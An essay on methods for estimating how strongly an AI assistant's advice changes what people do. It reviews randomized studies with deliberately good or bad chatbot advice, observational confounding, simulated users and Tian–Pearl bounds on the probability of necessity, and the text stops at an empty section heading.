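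A group of 300 people chose a fund without advice. Another 600 had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Participants didn't know this. The better fund was chosen by 63.7% of people without advice, 87.2% of those whose chatbot promoted it, and 34.4% of those whose chatbot promoted the worse one.

Participants thus agreed with good advice more often than with bad advice (87.2% versus 65.6% of the time), but bad advice had the larger effect on the share who chose the better fund. It cut that share by 29.3 percentage points, while good advice raised it by 23.6. Bad advice also had more people to convert, because most participants would have chosen the better fund without advice. If nobody moved away from the fund that the chatbot promoted, good advice changed the choice of about 65% of those who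 would otherwise have chosen the worse fund, and bad advice changed the choice of about 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen the better one.

The researchers ran the group without advice and the chatbot groups on different days, so only the comparison between the two kinds of advice, which showed a 52.8-point gap, was fully randomized. Adjusting for participants' characteristics made little difference to the two parts of that gap, which became 21.6 and 30.2 points.

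Splitting participants by how much they invested shows that the popularity of a choice matters more here than its quality. The fees and advice could not have affected the split, because participants chose the amount before they saw the fees or received any advice.

| Amount invested | Fund promoted | Chose it without advice | Chose it when promoted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 units or more | Better | 87.7% | 95.0% | 7 points |
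| 67 units or more | Worse | 12.3% | 51.6% | 39 points |
| 66 units or less | Better | 28.1% | 74.4% | 46 points |
| 66 units or less | Worse | 71.9% | 84.2% | 12 points |

Most people in both groups preferred the fund with the lower percentage fee, which was a mistake for those investing less. Promoting the unpopular fund changed many more choices than promoting the popular one. The largest effect in the table came from good advice to choose a fund that few people would have chosen unaided.

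Researchers can also use the gap between the two kinds of advice to compare advisers. The gap was 54.8 points for a chatbot presented as belonging to the investor's bank, even though investors knew the bank could profit from their choice. It was only 31.3 points for another participant who had a financial reason to promote one fund. In the donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, AI and human advisers suggested similar sums. The experiment would have tested their influence better if they had suggested £10 or £80 at random.

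### Right and wrong answers

In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne's *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen. The chatbot was right on three randomly chosen questions and wrong on the others, and participants could check other sources. After adjustment for participants' characteristics and behaviour, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right. Participants visited other sources about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, which suggests they didn't notice which answers needed checking. On ordinary websites, 82 people checked all six answers and 63 checked none.

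The study had no group without a chatbot, so it has no direct base rate for the wrong answers. Some participants would probably have chosen them anyway, because the researchers used the most common misleading answer from search results. For example, one question was which single man-eating animal was responsible for the most deaths. The correct answer was a particular tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. The share of people who chose the mosquito when the chatbot named the tigress would understate the base rate, because the chatbot was steering them towards the tigress. Randomising which of the three wrong options the chatbot gave would help separate the chatbot's influence from common mistakes.

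The study also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and friendly language. The estimated increase in agreement with the warm chatbot was almost the same when it was wrong (p = .030) as when it was right (p = .057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first result, which was statistically significant, but there is little evidence that warmth makes people especially likely to accept mistakes.

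*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used reasoning questions with a tempting wrong answer. A classic example is: if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant that randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

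| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the answer, among those who consulted the assistant | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly, including those who didn't consult it | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Answered correctly without access to it | 45.8% | 45.8% |

The 79.8% is an upper limit on how often the assistant changed people's answers. Access to wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and participants consulted the assistant on 52.8% of those questions. Dividing the first figure by the second, as with the hospital chatbot in the last section, gives a fall of about 27 points when people consulted it. In the remaining cases where people followed a wrong answer, most would have got the question wrong anyway, and many would presumably have made the same tempting mistake. The assistant therefore changed between 27% and 80% of the answers, probably nearer 27%.

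An assistant that is often wrong can also change how people treat its later advice. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They may have become more suspicious of the assistant, but they also did better on the questions without it (64.2% correct, compared with 42.4%), so some of them probably knew the answer. Giving each person only one bad suggestion is a safer way to estimate the effect of a single one.

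### Interchangeable details

Researchers can also randomise a detail that doesn't affect the quality of the advice. Suppose the assistant advises 1,000 overworked users to show their manager a task list, and software randomly adds "on Tuesday" for half of them and "on Thursday" for the rest. Researchers later survey all the users about whether they showed their manager a list and, if so, on which day.

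| | Tuesday | Thursday | Another day | No list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant said Tuesday | 90 | 30 | 90 | 290 |
| Assistant said Thursday | 40 | 70 | 100 | 290 |

In total, 90 + 70 = 160 users chose the day the assistant suggested to them, and 30 + 40 = 70 chose the day it suggested to the other users. If the suggestion had no effect, these totals would be equal on average, even if Tuesday were more popular, because the assistant suggested each day to the same number of users. The 70 mismatches therefore estimate how many of the matches are coincidences, which leaves about 90 due to the assistant. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the expected number of matches among these 230 users would be 115 if the suggestion had no effect, with a standard deviation of √(230 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.6, and 160 is about six standard deviations higher.

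This design avoids several problems with resemblance scores. Both groups discussed the same subject and received the same main advice, so differences in subject or main advice can't explain why one group chose Tuesday more often. The design also works for standard advice, whose effect a yoked comparison would cancel out. It requires only a simple detector, although the detector may miss Tuesday when a user writes "the day after tomorrow".

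The matches show where the day came from, but not whether the assistant influenced the decision to make a list. In each group, 210 of the 500 users (42%) brought one. This would happen whether the suggestion had persuaded many of them or all 420 had already planned to bring a list and some took only the day from the assistant. Telling these cases apart would require a group that did not receive the suggestion about the list. The suggestion can also influence a user without the day matching, for instance if it persuaded the user to make a list but the manager was away until Friday.

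The details must be interchangeable. If the manager has a deadline on Wednesday, Tuesday could be a bad day to ask for help, and the suggested day might affect whether users bring a list at all. The software should also not vary the day if the user has already mentioned one. More options reduce coincidental matches. If the assistant picked from five equally popular days, only about one in five users who chose a day independently would match it.

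### Answers before and after advice

A researcher can instead record the user's answer before the advice and again afterwards. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance to the advice that the user moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a user expects a project to take 40 hours, the assistant says 80, and the user settles on 55. The weight given to the advice is (55 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 15/40, or 0.375. A user who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it completely has a weight of 1. A final estimate below 40 or above 80 gives a weight outside this range, which is harder to interpret.

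| First | Advice | Final | Weight | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | Undefined | The formula divides by zero when the user already agrees |
| 78 | 80 | 70 | −4 | A small initial gap exaggerates the change |
| 40 | 80 | 90 | 1.25 | The user went beyond the advice |
| 40 | 80 | 35 | −0.125 | The user moved away from the advice |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 0 | The user may still have become less confident |

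Leaving out users with an undefined weight removes those who already agreed with the assistant, so the average no longer describes everyone. Setting negative weights to 0 and those above 1 to 1 keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it hides users who moved away from the advice. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone went halfway or that half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

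There is evidence that the case in the last row of the table occurs in practice. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports on an experiment with 440 people. Participants who rejected conflicting advice that was presented as coming from AI lost more confidence than those who accepted it. People who were already unsure may have reacted differently from the start, but a weight of zero doesn't prove that advice had no effect.

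People also change their minds without any advice, and randomising the advice helps to separate those changes from its influence. Suppose users who start at 40 hours settle on 55 after hearing 80, while others who start at 40 settle on 50 after hearing 60. The 20-hour difference in advice made a 5-hour difference to the final answer, so the weight on the advice is 5/20, or 0.25, rather than the 0.375 (15/40) calculated from the first group alone. If the relationship is a straight line, users who heard their own figure of 40 repeated back would have ended at 45, so 5 of the 15 hours in the first group's change came from second thoughts or from being asked again.

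Asking for a first answer may affect the result. Some people will defend their first estimate, and others will think about the question more carefully than they would in an ordinary chat. As with diaries, a researcher can test this by asking only a random half of users for a first answer. Choices such as whether to resign have no numerical distance, so the switch fraction described earlier replaces the weight of advice.

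### Distrust and influence

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes compared people's answers before and after receiving advice to test whether those who distrust AI resist its advice. Their three experiments, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, involved more than 1,250 people, according to the Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?") (Antipov, 2026). Participants said whether they would prefer a human or an AI adviser, and most chose a human. They then made a provisional investment with real money, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could then change how much they invested.

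Participants took the AI's advice into account about as much as human advice. In one experiment, those who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but the AI's advice didn't influence them any less. Musso and Kappes (2023) had presented a poster on two experiments, presumably two of the three, with 138 and 578 people. Musso reports in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that these 716 people also used the two kinds of advice similarly.

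Because the experiments randomised the adviser, second thoughts should be about equally common in both groups and mostly cancel out in the comparison. But if two advisers had similar influence, both effects could be large or both could be small. Measuring the size of either effect would require a group that reconsidered without advice, or advice with randomised content.

Other investment experiments also suggest that people's preference between advisers is a poor predictor of whose advice they follow. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's, but most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser.

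In both studies of right and wrong answers, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to accept its wrong answers. However, both measured trust after the task, so catching the AI's mistakes may have lowered some participants' trust. Distrust may also protect people mainly by discouraging them from consulting AI, which wouldn't help in an experiment where everyone receives its advice.

### The ethics of deliberately bad advice

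Deliberately bad advice can harm people, and it usually involves deceiving them, since warning them that a particular answer is wrong would defeat the purpose. The fund experiment, the search study and Shaw and Nave's experiments all had ethics board approval and participants' consent. The possible harm was also small. At the index's average growth rate, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 9 pence. Shaw and Nave debriefed participants, which matters because someone who leaves with a false answer may repeat it to others.

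A company shouldn't test deliberately wrong advice on people who rely on its commercial assistant. They ask about their own health, money and relationships, and accepting general terms of service isn't meaningful consent to being misled. The company also can't reliably limit the damage, because users may act on the advice or pass it on before the company corrects it.

Small stakes make these experiments safer but their results harder to apply elsewhere. Someone with 9 pence to lose has little reason to check the chatbot's arithmetic, and might be much more careful with a pension. Shaw and Nave's experiment with payment and feedback suggests that people reject more bad advice when they have a reason to, although most still accepted the wrong answers they received.

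Researchers can often avoid giving bad advice, because agreement is informative when few people would have made the choice unaided, and an unusual choice can still be good. For example, they can recommend the less popular fund to people who invested small amounts. An assistant that knows two equally good ways to discuss a workload can randomly recommend either the common one or the unusual one. When experts don't know which of two reasonable options is better, randomising between them can also show which one helps users more.

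## Estimating influence from records without an experiment

Most conversation logs come from ordinary use, without randomisation. A researcher can still compare overworked users who received the task-list suggestion with those who didn't, but the two groups will differ in other ways too, because users ask about what they are already considering and the assistant tailors its advice to what they ask. Someone who has half decided to confront their manager will describe the workload in detail and receive the task-list suggestion, while someone who would rather avoid the manager may ask how to sleep better.

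A diagram of the causes has two lines:

- lean → the user's messages → suggestion → action
- lean → action

The *lean* is whatever inclined the user towards a list before the assistant mentioned one, such as tidy habits or a sister's advice. The researcher wants to know how strongly the suggestion affects the action. But the lean makes both more likely, so they would tend to occur together even if the suggestion had no effect. Statisticians call a common cause like this a *confounder*.

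In this invented log of 1,000 users, the suggestion has no effect at all.

| | Received the suggestion | Didn't receive it |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaning towards a list** | 200 of 400 brought one (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| **Not leaning towards a list** | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| **Everyone** | 210 of 500 (42%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The last row shows a gap of 24 percentage points, due entirely to users' existing leaning towards a list. A real log contains only that row, because nobody recorded which users were leaning that way. The error can also go the other way. If the assistant doesn't suggest a list to users who already seem to be making one, those who receive the suggestion will be the least inclined to make a list, and useful advice can appear to have no effect.

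### Influence and prior similarity

Social scientists have the same problem when they study whether friends influence each other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, use the example of Joey, who jumps off a bridge, and his friend Ian, who jumps too. Ian may be copying Joey, they may have become friends because they both enjoy thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing.

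Suppose the records show who is friends with whom and who jumped when, but not who enjoys thrills. Joey's jump suggests that he enjoys thrills and, since friends tend to be alike, that his friend Ian does too. Ian is therefore more likely to jump, whether or not he would copy anyone. Shalizi and Thomas prove that such records can't separate influence from prior similarity without strong assumptions, even if they include everyone's past behaviour. Similarly, in a chat log, an AI's suggestion to bring a list is a sign that the user wrote like someone who might bring one.

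Christakis and Fowler proposed a way round this, using one-sided friendships in which Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian. If Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's, influence seems the likely reason. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and the same asymmetry appeared. It can arise when people who are named as friends differ in the hidden trait from the people who name them, and the trait affects behaviour more strongly at some levels than at others.

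A record of everything about people that affects the behaviour would solve the problem, and so would a record of everything that affects who becomes friends with whom. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) warns that controlling for all such factors is generally impossible unless researchers have a high degree of control over data collection. An AI company has more of this control than most researchers, because it can store all the text the assistant had when it made a suggestion.

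### Stated plans and matched conversations

The simplest adjustment is to exclude users who had mentioned a plan to make a list before the assistant suggested it. This assumes users write down whatever they are leaning towards. Suppose half of the leaning users in the table said they might make a list, and the rest only dropped hints that affected the assistant's reply but were missed by the coder. If both halves were equally likely to receive the suggestion, excluding those who said so leaves 300 users who received it, of whom 110 brought a list (37%), and 450 who didn't, of whom 65 brought one (14%). This reduces the gap only from 24 percentage points to 22.

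In matching, the researcher pairs each user who received the suggestion with one who wrote similar things but didn't receive it, then compares what they did. The method assumes that no remaining difference between the two users affects both whether they receive the suggestion and what they do. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among friends that matched people on 46 characteristics. They object that unrecorded traits could still account for part of the influence the study found.

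When two users' chats match very closely but the assistant gave them different advice, the difference may be due to chance, since assistants usually choose their words partly at random. A researcher with access to the assistant can rerun it many times on a conversation, up to the point of the suggestion, to estimate how often it recommends a list there. If it does so in 60% of the reruns, then the user's real reply had about a 60% chance of including the list, and the user's own inclination had no further influence on whether it did. Among users whose conversations had that same chance, comparing those who got the list with those who didn't comes close to an experiment.

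The reruns must use the same version of the assistant and the same full input, including hidden instructions and memories of earlier chats. Conversations in which the assistant always or never recommends a list can't be used for the estimate. Replies without a list will probably contain other advice instead, so the result compares one suggestion with another. Users who asked for new replies until they got one they liked have chosen their own advice, so the researcher should count only the first reply.

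### When both sides keep reacting

*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) analyses this problem as it arises in conversations. The study used the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors at Crisis Text Line, a service where volunteer counsellors exchange text messages with people in distress. The goal was to learn which counsellors' habits lead to better conversations, so that the service could assign more conversations to those counsellors.

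Two biases can distort these estimates. The first arises because counsellors talk to different texters. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75% of conversations reached a proper close instead of the texter dropping out, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m., so a counsellor who works nights may look better than one who works afternoons. The second arises because counsellors react to what texters say. They write "you're welcome" after a texter thanks them, so the phrase will be more common in successful conversations even though it didn't make them successful.

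Matching conversations on the issue discussed removes only part of the first bias, since nobody can observe a texter's state of mind. Zhang and colleagues instead compared counsellors working the same shift, because the service assigns texters at random within a shift. To deal with the second bias, they measured each counsellor's habits in half the conversations and the outcomes in the other half, so that a grateful texter could no longer affect both measurements.

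These corrections changed the results a good deal. Counsellors who had longer conversations had seemed much better at reaching a proper close, but this was mostly because abandoned conversations are short, and no significant effect remained after correction. The apparent benefit of upbeat language was also largely due to circumstances. Writing longer messages and echoing the texter's words were still associated with better ratings. This is a reason to give counsellors who do so more conversations, but it is weaker evidence that other counsellors would improve if they learned to do the same.

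An AI company could use the same approach if its servers happen to assign users at random to one of two versions of an assistant. For each version, it would measure how often the assistant suggests a list in one set of conversations and how often users bring a list in another set. The result would be the effect of using one version instead of the other, which includes the effects of all their other differences.

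### Sudden surges of interest

Chance events sometimes change who sees a suggestion for reasons unrelated to what those people were already inclined to do. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used sudden surges of visitors to Amazon product pages to estimate how many clicks on recommendations led to pages people would have visited anyway. They call these convenience clicks, as opposed to causal ones. For example, someone shopping for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat but would have searched for a hat without the recommendation.

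Suppose the page for the gloves usually gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 clicks on the hat. One day a television programme features the gloves, and there are 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. If interest in the hat itself hasn't changed, the estimate is

causal click rate = extra clicks ÷ extra visits = 30/1,000 = 3%

At that rate, the usual 100 visits would produce only 3 causal clicks, so the other 9 were convenience clicks.

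The real figures were similar. In nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people, the researchers found more than 4,000 products whose traffic surged to at least five times its usual level. The causal click rate was about 3%. No more than a quarter of the usual clicks were causal, and the rest would probably have happened without the recommendations. Recommendations accounted for about 30% of visits to product pages, and a quarter of that is roughly 8%. This fits an experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views by 5–9%.

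The method assumes that the surge didn't also increase interest in the recommended product. A talk show appearance, for example, may increase sales of all an author's books. Sharma, Hofman and Watts therefore discarded surges in which direct visits to a recommended product, such as those from searches, varied by more than 30% of the size of the surge. The method also assumes that people who arrive in a surge respond to recommendations much as other visitors do, though in this study their interests were somewhat more focused than usual.

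A television programme about back pain might prompt thousands of people to ask an AI assistant about it, and the assistant might always advise them to raise their computer screen. The number of extra monitor stands sold per extra conversation would then estimate the effect of the advice, as long as the programme hadn't mentioned screens. Sales to people who never used the assistant would help to check this.

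### Rollouts and outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company, some of whom gained access, at different times, to an AI tool that suggested replies during customer chats. After adjusting only for date and location, workers with the tool solved 24% more problems per hour than workers without it, but they had been more productive to begin with. Comparing each worker with their own earlier performance, and adjusting for experience, reduced the estimated effect to 15%. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace if neither had used the tool.

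The study measured uptake as *adherence*, the share of suggestions that a worker followed, either by copying them or by typing something very similar. Average adherence was 38%. One of the tool's suggestions was "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", and a worker who had always opened with something like it would still count as following the suggestion.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the fifth of workers who followed the most suggestions in their first month became nearly 25% more productive, compared with 10% for the fifth who followed the fewest. They point out that following the advice may not be the reason, since the workers who follow it may be those with the most to gain. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the lowest-performing fifth of workers followed 39% of suggestions and the highest-performing fifth 18%. At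 Alibaba, comparing workers who follow advice with those who ignore it would therefore mean comparing weaker workers with stronger ones.

The tool in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study sometimes broke down for a few minutes or hours, once because an engineer's test crashed it. If outages happen at random, the affected chats show how people work without suggestions. After a month with the tool, workers handled chats during outages only slightly faster than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed the advice closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored it.

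Workers had apparently learned from the suggestions, so comparing their usual performance with their performance during an outage would leave out what they had learned and underestimate the tool's influence. Outages also may not be random. Chats were 15–25% shorter during outages than before the tool arrived, but only 10–15% shorter when the tool was working. Taken literally, this would mean that workers were faster without the tool. The researchers caution that the outage estimates are noisy and that customers may have had different kinds of problems during outages.

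A chatbot outage usually removes the whole conversation, not just one suggestion, and many users will ask again when it is working. A fault in a single feature, such as reminders, would be more informative.

### How probable was the message?

A language model can estimate the missing comparison from the text alone. Such models assign a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole message. The researcher calculates the probability of the user's message u twice, once with the complete history h and once with the suggestion s deleted from it:

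log-ratio = log P(u | h) − log P(u | h without s)

A log-ratio of zero means the suggestion made the message no more probable. Here are invented probabilities for the overworked user's message, where each phrase's probability depends on the words before it.

| Phrase | With the suggestion | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm bringing her" | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 5 |
| "a sheet" | 0.03 | 0.006 | 5 |
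| "with everything" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 |
| "on my plate" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Whole message | 0.0000012 | 0.000000024 | 50 |

The log-ratio is log 50, or 3.9 in natural logarithms. The method needs no labelled examples, works when the user rewords the suggestion, and shows which words the suggestion made more probable. But the factor of 50 applies only to this exact message. The probability that the user would bring a list, however they worded it, might have risen only from 30% to 42%. A refusal would also get a high score, as it would with a next-turn classifier.

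A more serious flaw is that the later turns already react to the suggestion. Suppose the user had asked "Should the list include meetings?" one turn after receiving it. Deleting only the suggestion leaves this question in the history, and its mention of a list might raise the message's probability without the suggestion to 0.000001, which reduces the ratio from 50 to 1.2. The more the user talked about the advice, the less influence it would seem to have had. Deleting every later turn avoids this, but also discards things the user would have said anyway, such as the remark about seeing the manager tomorrow. The method is therefore most reliable for the user's first message after the suggestion, and least reliable when the user acts on the suggestion later.

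The lean can also produce a high ratio. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014) raises a similar possibility, that a shared topic can explain why two people's messages match in length. Including the earlier conversation in h removes some of this confounding, but only to the extent that the conversation reveals the lean. If the assistant's advice draws on memories that the model doesn't have, the suggestion gives the model new information about the user, and the log-ratio counts the effect of that information as influence.

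Finally, the model has to be good at predicting what users write, and models trained as assistants may not be. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an alternative, UserLM, trained on users' messages in real chats.

### Simulated users

If the later turns are the problem, a researcher can generate new ones with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the part of a person. The researcher takes the real conversation up to the suggestion, removes the suggestion, and lets the simulated user and the assistant continue. After many repetitions, the share of simulated users who decide to bring a list serves as the base rate, in place of a withheld arm.

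Comparing real users who saw the suggestion with simulated users who didn't can misestimate its effect. Suppose 42% of real users bring a list after seeing the suggestion and 30% would bring one without it. If 38% of simulated users bring a list without the suggestion, the estimated effect is 4 points instead of 12. Simulating users both with and without the suggestion is better, because any error that is the same in both cases cancels out. But this works only if simulated users respond to the suggestion as strongly as real users do.

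Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied a similar response, user pushback, in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Language models wrote simulated versions of the user's next message, and a model judge labelled whether each real or simulated message pushed back against the assistant.

| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference | Real users' difference |
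|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points | 12 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8 points | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 20 points | 12 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6 points | 12 points |

The Claude results are imprecise because they cover only 200 conversations. Real users pushed back after about 20% of challenges and 8% of endorsements. Luna was closer to these rates than Sol was, but much worse at reproducing the difference between the two rates. Some of this shortfall may come from the labelling, because many of Luna's messages insisted on the original request while seeming to clarify it. Allowing for this, Huang estimates that Luna's difference was 5 to 8 points too small, rather than 12.

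Luna seemed to react mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a model judge rated incorrect, Luna pushed back 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one case, the user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained what was wrong with it. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but didn't make it respond more to being challenged.

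A simulator could be a poor guide to what people do without advice. The model playing the overworked user was trained on a great deal of career advice and may produce a list unprompted more often than people do, which would make the suggestion look less influential. Simulated users also tend to accept advice too readily, which would make it look more influential. Simulated shoppers in *CustomerSim* (2026) often accepted products that didn't meet their own stated requirements. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulated ones stayed interested when real customers lost interest. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

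Better models won't necessarily fix this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concluded that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when testing assistants. But judging which assistant is better is a different task from estimating how much one suggestion changes what people do.

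When a language model simulates users, realistic answers are weak evidence that it can estimate effects accurately. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three older, small models simulate 59,508 participants in a real experiment on climate messages in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. Errors were largest for what people did, as opposed to what they believed. Belief in climate change and action correlated at only 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 in one model's answers. A simulated user who agrees that a list is a good idea may therefore be more likely to make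 one than a real user would be.

Confounding can return inside the simulation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start to play a serious athlete, because such conversations usually involve athletes. The two coaches then have different clients, although the researcher gave the model the same description of the man each time. In the same way, a simulated user who hears about a task list may become more organised than one who doesn't. Calculating a log-ratio can have this effect too, because it involves deleting a suggestion.

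Lin and colleagues suggest checking for this with a *negative control*, a question whose answer the advice can't affect. For example, the researcher might ask the simulated users after the conversation how long they have worked for their employer. If 60% of those who heard the suggestion report more than five years, compared with 40% of those who didn't, the suggestion has changed who the model is playing. Adding such details to the description at the start reduces the problem if they are relevant to the advice and the action. Less relevant details sometimes made it worse.

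Simulators are best tested against a real experiment. A company that has already withheld one suggestion at random can check whether its simulated users reproduce the measured effect before relying on them for similar suggestions. It can use the same experiment to test matching and log-ratios. Simulators seem to be worst at predicting behaviour, so the test should measure what users did, not just what they said they would do.

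## Crediting a single action to a suggestion

In the invented experiment that randomly withheld the task-list suggestion, 42% of users who saw the suggestion gave their manager a list, compared with 30% of those who didn't see it. Suppose the overworked user was one of the 210 people who saw it and gave their manager a list. We can't tell from the average effect of 12 percentage points whether this user would have given their manager one anyway.

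The *probability of necessity*, or PN, is the chance that someone who saw the suggestion and acted would not have acted without it. If Y₁ and Y₀ are again the outcomes with and without the suggestion,

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | saw the suggestion, Y₁ = 1)

### Between 29% and 100%

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what data can reveal about this probability. Let p₁ be the rate of action with the suggestion and p₀ the rate without it. If chance decides who sees the suggestion, and p₁ is at least as high as p₀, then

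(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

With rates of 42% and 30%, the lower limit is 0.12/0.42, or 29%, and the upper limit is 0.42/0.42, or 100%. The range is this wide because very different mixtures of users would produce the same two rates.

| Out of 100 users | If the suggestion puts nobody off | If it puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a list either way | 30 | 0 |
| Bring one only if they see the suggestion | 12 | 42 |
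| Bring one only if they don't see it | 0 | 30 |
| Never bring one | 58 | 28 |

In both columns, 42 users bring a list after seeing the suggestion and 30 bring one without it. But the suggestion was necessary for 12 of the 42 in the first column and for all 42 in the second. If the suggestion discourages d users in every 100 from bringing a list, it must persuade 12 + d others to produce the same average effect, so PN is (12 + d)/42.

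If the suggestion never deters anyone, PN is exactly 29%. Statisticians call this assumption *monotonicity*. It's doubtful here, since some people resent being told how to talk to their manager. PN would pass 50% if the suggestion deterred more than 9% of users.

A bigger sample wouldn't remove the gap between the two limits. With 500 users in each group, the lower limit could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 40% because of sampling error. A million users would put it very close to 29% but leave the upper limit at 100%. Each user reveals only one of the two outcomes, so adding users makes the rates more precise but doesn't show how the outcomes pair up within one person. Tian and Pearl's limits are the narrowest possible without stronger assumptions or another kind of data.

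### What would narrow the range

Facts about users from before the suggestion can narrow the range. Suppose half the users are habitual list-makers, of whom 80% bring a list with the suggestion and 58% without it. For everyone else, the rates are 4% and 2%, so the overall rates are still 42% and 30%. Because 80% and 58% add up to 138%, at least 38% of list-makers must bring a list with or without the suggestion, so it was necessary for at most 42 of every 80 who brought one after receiving it. The range for list-makers is 28% to 53%, and the range for all users shrinks to 29% to 55%.

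*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) describes a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which the same approach narrowed a related range. The upper limit on the share of patients whose outcome depended on the treatment fell from 23.7% to 16.8%. But dividing users by dozens of traits soon leaves groups too small to give reliable rates.

Users who bring a list after the suggestion are probably at least as likely as the average user to have brought one without it. Under this mild assumption, at least 30% of them would have brought one anyway, so PN is at most 70%. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) finds that such assumptions can substantially narrow the range of possible PN values.

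The range also applies only to people randomly assigned to see the suggestion. For users who asked for advice, the experiment alone sets no limits on PN, because those who ask may differ from those who don't. Combining the experiment with records of what people chose for themselves can give an answer. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit in which a man died after choosing to take a drug, and the court wants to know whether the drug killed him.

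| | Deaths per 1,000 with the drug | Deaths per 1,000 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decided who took it | 16 | 14 |
| Patients decided | 2 | 28 |

The experiment alone suggests that the drug is unlikely to have caused a given death among those who took it, since (16 − 14)/16 is only 12.5%. But it also implies that 28 of the 2,000 patients in the second row would have died if none had taken the drug. The patients who avoided it already account for all 28 deaths, so the drug must have caused both deaths among those who chose it, and PN is 100%. Real data will rarely give such a definite answer, but an AI company could combine an experiment with its ordinary logs in the same way, provided both cover the same kind of user.

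### When "anyway" has no clear meaning

These calculations assume that each user either would or wouldn't have brought a list without the suggestion. The usual test, called the *but-for test*, is whether the action would have happened without the suggestion. In some cases, the answer is misleading or depends on the wording of the question.

| What happened | Would the user have brought a list without the suggestion? |
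|---|---|
| A friend was about to give the same advice | Yes |
| The user would have acted a month later | Not this month, but yes by next month |
| The user had thought of a list but lacked the resolve | No, although the idea was the user's own |
| The user asked, "Should I give her a list?" and the assistant agreed | It depends on what the assistant would have replied instead |
| User and assistant built the plan over ten turns | Unclear, because removing one turn changes the rest |

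### A friend with the same advice

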